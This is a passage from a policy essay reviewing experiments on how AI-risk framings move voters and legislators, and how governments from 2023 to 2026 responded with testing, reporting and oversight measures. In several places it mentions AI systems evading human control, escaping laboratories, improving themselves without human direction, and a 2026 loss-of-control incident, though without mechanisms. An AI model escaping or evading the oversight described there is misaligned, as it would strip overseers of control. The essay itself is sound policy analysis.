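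The evidence on radical flanks applies least well to technologists because the radicals among them seldom use disruptive tactics such as blocking roads. They mostly differ from moderates in what they demand, and in the experiments that difference did little to help the moderates. A call to prohibit superintelligence may therefore do less than its supporters hope to make a request for pacing tools look reasonable to the public. Officials might react differently because bargaining over demands is part of their job. Opponents can also link moderates to radicals, as the Senate subcommittee did when it used Eaton and Russell against Pugwash, and Simpson and colleagues expect such links to weaken or even reverse any benefit. A more relevant experiment would show congressional staff the same moderate request from the same scientists, after half the staff had read a call for prohibition from equally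 eminent scientists.

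## Which framings moved policymakers: experiments and the official record

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on congressional staff that varies how much advocates ask for. The nearest published test used state legislators, but it varied how a think tank wrote about AI. Most other framing experiments used members of the public. Official speeches and laws fill part of the gap, because they show which framings governments took up and what they did next.

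### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists working with a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI and included either a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. Each of these three types emphasised either technological competition or ethics, making six versions. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

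The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the story or fact sheet and webinar registrations and attendance. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent compared with the background email, and stories by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Messages framed around ethics worked as well as those framed around competition, and party made no difference. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy.

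This is good evidence about attention, because it covers nearly every state legislator and records what their offices did during ordinary work. But it doesn't show whether legislators would adopt a policy. A legislator could click on the story of a wrongful arrest and later vote against limits on facial recognition, and in many offices an assistant probably did the clicking. The emails also asked for very little, went out a year before ChatGPT, and used no issue frame about human survival, so they cannot show how a legislator would react to an extinction warning attached to a call for a ban.

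The lack of a party difference may not have lasted. AI policy looked bipartisan at first, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four triggers that could make it partisan, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. A framing that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 could now associate its user with one of them.

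### The few other tests on officials

Experiments on serving politicians are rare, and most have nothing to do with AI. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes one that tested whether briefings changed legislators' positions on real bills, an outcome closer to a policy decision than a click is. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each of about 75 members of a southern state legislature four of them, chosen at random. The Center presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. However, Zelizer was working for a caucus inside the legislature, so legislators may have trusted him more than they would trust outside scientists.

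*Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, by Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg, describes an experiment with more than 6,000 candidates for Danish municipal councils, six weeks before the 2021 elections. The researchers expected candidates to care most about what rival parties were saying. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, statistics and public opinion interested them more. If legislators elsewhere behave similarly, a coalition might do better to send them incident counts and polls than news of a rival's speech. But these were local candidates in mid-campaign, and the experiment again measured only attention.

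*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) provides the most useful comparison between officials and the public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. Among 117 members of Parliament, it raised the estimate from about 26 to 28 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

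The MPs read slightly milder wording than the public did, but a second public survey with the MPs' wording gave nearly the same results as the first, so wording does not explain the gap. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching such a system on. The MPs were still about 9 percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat than the ordinary one, perhaps because they were less sure what a computer would do, or because they thought voters would forgive them for backing down. The sample is small and the scenario concerns a threat, not a request for regulation, but the results suggest that a warning about accidents can alarm voters much more than the politicians they elect.

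### Extinction, jobs and children

Critics of the Pause letter feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how serious it would be.

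Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, the existential headlines did appear to distract from immediate harms, lowering their perceived seriousness by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such effect.

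This is fairly strong evidence against distraction in individuals, at least just after they have read some headlines. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a committee has limited time for hearings, even if a person can worry about two dangers as easily as one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

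On the other side, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the evidence on policy debate and finds that attention to current harms did not fall, and in some cases grew, as talk of existential risk increased. Both sides could be right if one is measuring the amount of attention to current harms and the other its share of the total. Suppose a parliament holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, all about current harms, and 20 the next year, of which 8 are about extinction. Hearings on current harms have risen from 10 to 12, but their share has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent.

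A framing can recruit supporters poorly even if it doesn't harm other causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in between, and appealed more to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

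Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning groups and want advocates to change their message, so they had a stake in the result. Forced choices also measure only each message's relative strength, so the message that came last may still persuade people, and the one that came first may not get anybody to write to a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers expect concern about everyday harms to build support for wider measures against AI risk. This is doubtful, because a government could answer parents' fears with age limits on chatbots without regulating the training of frontier models.

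Longer arguments may work better than short messages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the danger of superintelligence. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of the researchers, and most of the audience probably already had some interest in the subject. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. That sentence calls for no particular action, so we can't infer from their agreement which policy they wanted.

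### Killer robots and the argument from error

Public experiments on autonomous weapons have a longer history, which began with a dispute over whether anyone should run them. In 2013 Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that a majority, including a majority of military personnel, opposed the weapons. Campaigners cared about such results because a clause in the laws of war appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, then varied the context and found that support rose when participants were told the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops.

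In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) and in comments on Horowitz's reply, Carpenter objected that the experiment had asked people to think only about short-term military advantage and had persuaded them to ignore their consciences. Horowitz (2016) answered in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so he had tested whether they would still oppose them after hearing favourable information. He thought a version in which the weapons performed worse than others was worth testing later, and he accepted that his sample was not representative. Carpenter's survey is a better guide to what people think is right when nobody is lobbying them, while Horowitz's is a better guide to how they might respond once a defence ministry starts making its case.

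Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later studied particular objections to autonomous weapons. Their 2022 study, described in PRCP's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, examined how a weapon's autonomy affects whether people approve of strikes that kill civilians, whether they consider such strikes ethical, and whom they blame. In a second experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a United Nations mission. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support rose quickly when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that a commander would take responsibility made no clear difference, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

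These results support Rosert and Sauer's warning that arguments about accuracy could fail as the machines improve. But the argument from dignity, which they preferred because better technology cannot undermine it, seems to persuade fewer people. A campaign may therefore have to choose between a persuasive argument and a durable one. PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting errors had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

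Framing the issue as international competition also weakens opposition to autonomous weapons. In a survey of 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?* found that people who perceived competition from other countries were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz told a student audience that moral qualms tend to disappear once people hear that adversaries are already building such weapons. Technologists who warn of an arms race may not realise that they are also giving people a reason to join it.

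### From voters to officials

There is only weak evidence for the common assumption among researchers that politicians respond to framing much as voters do. Its main support is a 2022 analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 experimental effects on elites and ordinary citizens. The effects differed significantly in size in only 19 cases and almost never pointed in opposite directions. But *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that only 28 of the treatments had significantly affected the public and only 30 had affected the elites. Since most treatments had very little effect on either group, the similar results are weak evidence that the two groups respond to framing in the same way.

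There are also practical reasons to expect officials to respond differently from survey participants. Officials have advisers, party leaders and prior commitments, and they usually hear the opposing case within days. They have to choose a remedy as well as agree that there is a danger. A survey participant can endorse "strong action on AI" without deciding who will inspect the data centres or which other bill will lose its place in the timetable.

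Public opinion can still influence officials indirectly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament became more willing to use military force when they learned that the public favoured it. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), American state legislators take their priorities from constituents and national politicians, and politically engaged partisans influence them most. So a message that persuades party activists could matter more than one that persuades the average voter, although most experiments measure effects on the average voter. The public's influence on AI policy seems to have been modest so far. The dissertation *Setting the Agenda for AI* found that experts drove the US policy agenda and that the public played no key part in directing attention to social and ethical issues.

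### Borrowed language and adopted demands

Officials can repeat a coalition's phrases or stress the same danger without adopting its demand, which would mean doing the specific thing it asked for or requiring others to do it. Researchers can measure borrowed language quite precisely. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), for example, compares states' advice to schools with a toolkit from an outside group, TeachAI, by counting shared sequences of words and using a language model to score how similar the sentences are in meaning. The paper suggests that states rely on outside groups partly because their own agencies lack time, money or expertise. Governments that suddenly need a position on superintelligence may do so for the same reasons.

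Counting words cannot show whether policymakers adopted a demand. "AI could escape human control, so we will ban it" and "AI could escape human control, so we will fund a study" contain nearly the same words, but they are four levels apart on the demand scale. In Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of the US policy agenda, broad statements about AI ethics often failed to become specific policies. Schiff suggests that the proposed solutions may have been technically impractical or politically unacceptable, or that the agencies concerned lacked the power to carry them out.

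The table below shows the two kinds of adoption separately for several official texts. Its last column shows where officials' promises, requirements and proposals fall on the demand scale.

| Date | Official text | Danger it stressed | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament | Extinction | An international panel of experts | 1 |
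| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Compulsory reports on large training runs and safety tests | 2 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm, loss of control | Shared research on risks | 1 |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Losing a technological race | Fewer rules, government tests for security risks | 1 |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Serious AI incidents | Voluntary outside testing and shared alerts | 2 |
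| November 2026 | António Guterres's appeal | AI risks in general | A global framework with independent oversight | 1 to 2 |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham's appeal | AI improving itself without human direction | An international compact on oversight and disclosure | 2 |

### Extinction in 2023

The extinction statement was very successful at getting political leaders to repeat its language. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the subject of extinction risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence aloud to the parliament. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech a week before the summit and warned that humanity might in extreme cases lose control of AI completely.

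In the same speech Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The two positions were compatible, because a government could accept the extinction statement completely without changing its policy. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed mainly to cooperate on research and share their approaches to risk. Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test new models, though no law required them to.

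Biden's order of October 2023 went further, although it did not quote any letter. It required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power, to hand over the results of safety tests, and to report large computing clusters. The Pause letter's secondary demands had included tracking large pools of computing power, so the government adopted something close to one of them while ignoring the pause itself. The order's definition of a dangerous model included the potential to evade human control, which put language about loss of control into a binding text.

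It is hard to say how much the letters contributed. Officials had been discussing computing thresholds with companies and think tanks, and companies' voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023 already included safety testing. The letters probably made it easier to prioritize these ideas, but they are unlikely to have been the only source.

### Competition and security in 2025

By early 2025, American officials had changed their vocabulary. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration titled its July action plan *Winning the Race*.

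*Setting the Agenda for AI* had already found that American officials absorbed ethical concerns into their interest in innovation and rivalry with other countries. Those concerns then lost their separate place in policy. Under the plan, the national standards agency was to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and Britain's renamed institute said that its work would not cover bias or freedom of speech. If talk of a larger danger ever pushed present harms off an official agenda, it did so more clearly in these two cases than in any from 2023, and that talk was mostly about security and competition.

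Yet part of the safety programme survived under the new name. The action plan recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and invest in research on interpreting and controlling AI. Anthropic had asked for the testing in March, also on national security grounds. The British institute also kept testing models. A demand can therefore survive a change of framing if it suits the new one. Government testing fitted a policy of national strength quite well because officials could use it to learn what American and Chinese models could do, while a licence fitted badly because it might delay an American company.

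Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the direction of policy to technology companies' lobbying power and the administration's own preferences, in the absence of strong public interest. This is a more plausible explanation than poor wording. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement had better-known conservative supporters than the Pause letter, but it drew no comparable response from Washington.

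### Control returns in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* helped make pacing a familiar word in Washington, but by December Congress had not passed a law to support the pacing tools the letter requested. The FRONTIER Act's audits could help a government check whether companies were observing a slowdown, but the bill mainly calls for domestic scrutiny, while the letter asked for tools that countries could use together.

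Statements from outside the United States came closer together. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Paris Call of 9 November. The Next Web reported that its signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signer can decide that testing is not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

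Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The AI Red Lines campaign had wanted an agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Guterres kept the idea of an international agreement with a deadline, but a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything, and he cannot make governments negotiate one.

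Burnham, the British prime minister, came closest to the language of the strongest letters. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The "Manchester Compact" he wants the G20 countries to adopt would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. These are mostly level 2 requests. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Like Sunak, he put off domestic legislation even though he had described a danger that could justify a halt.

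American states have adopted more demands while saying less about the danger. California has enacted SB 53, and New York will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, had contained both the 72-hour deadline and the annual audit. Both became law in other states within two years, but without SB 1047's power to stop a dangerous release.

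### Incidents, elections and better models

Officials often changed their language after events other than letters. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, mostly because Republicans moved to majority support. AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences.

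The open letters are one of those influences. The second survey began about six weeks after the Pause letter and was still running when the extinction statement appeared. Nobody can separate the letters' effect from that of the product that prompted them. The 2025 superintelligence statement offers a partial comparison. It asked for more than either earlier letter and had many more signatures, but it arrived without a comparable surprise in what the public could see AI do, and governments responded much less.

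The public also seems to respond more to incidents than to warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first concrete example of loss of control, and several companies made stronger requests afterwards. Burnham and Guterres spoke within four months of the break-in, but they had also seen AI companies call for a slowdown, so the incident does not fully explain their statements either.

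Elections best explain the American change in vocabulary in 2025. It came within weeks of the change of president, while models were becoming more capable. If capability alone set the agenda, safety should have become more prominent. But an election cannot explain why Britain renamed its institute seven months after its own change of government. The wish to stay close to Washington and attract investment probably mattered more there. The American midterms of November 2026 also cannot explain that year's state laws, which legislators had passed before the vote.

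A warning can still matter when an incident or election sets the timing, because officials in a hurry use ideas that already exist. SB 1047 already contained an audit clause when Illinois wanted one. *Pacing the Frontier* had circulated the idea of buying time before Burnham needed language to describe a tipping point. Such influence is difficult to prove without drafts or correspondence, and politicians may also have heard these ideas from company executives or their own advisers.

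### Framings that gave governments a way to continue

In the older cases, the framings that gained ground each suggested a remedy that let the main activity continue. Concern about fallout led to underground testing, and concern about laboratory safety led to containment. When the debate over killer robots was framed around humanitarian law, opponents of a treaty could answer that existing rules were enough. Even nuclear winter, which had seemed to require deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, became an argument for existing policy once the Pentagon had accepted the science.

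Loss of control, at least in its strongest form, is harder to address this way. Moving the work elsewhere does not help if a system might escape any laboratory, and passing a test gives little assurance if nobody knows how to test for the danger. Governments have so far treated loss of control as a problem that oversight and testing can manage. That may be correct for present models, but it is also the view that requires the least of companies and of governments that want to stay ahead.
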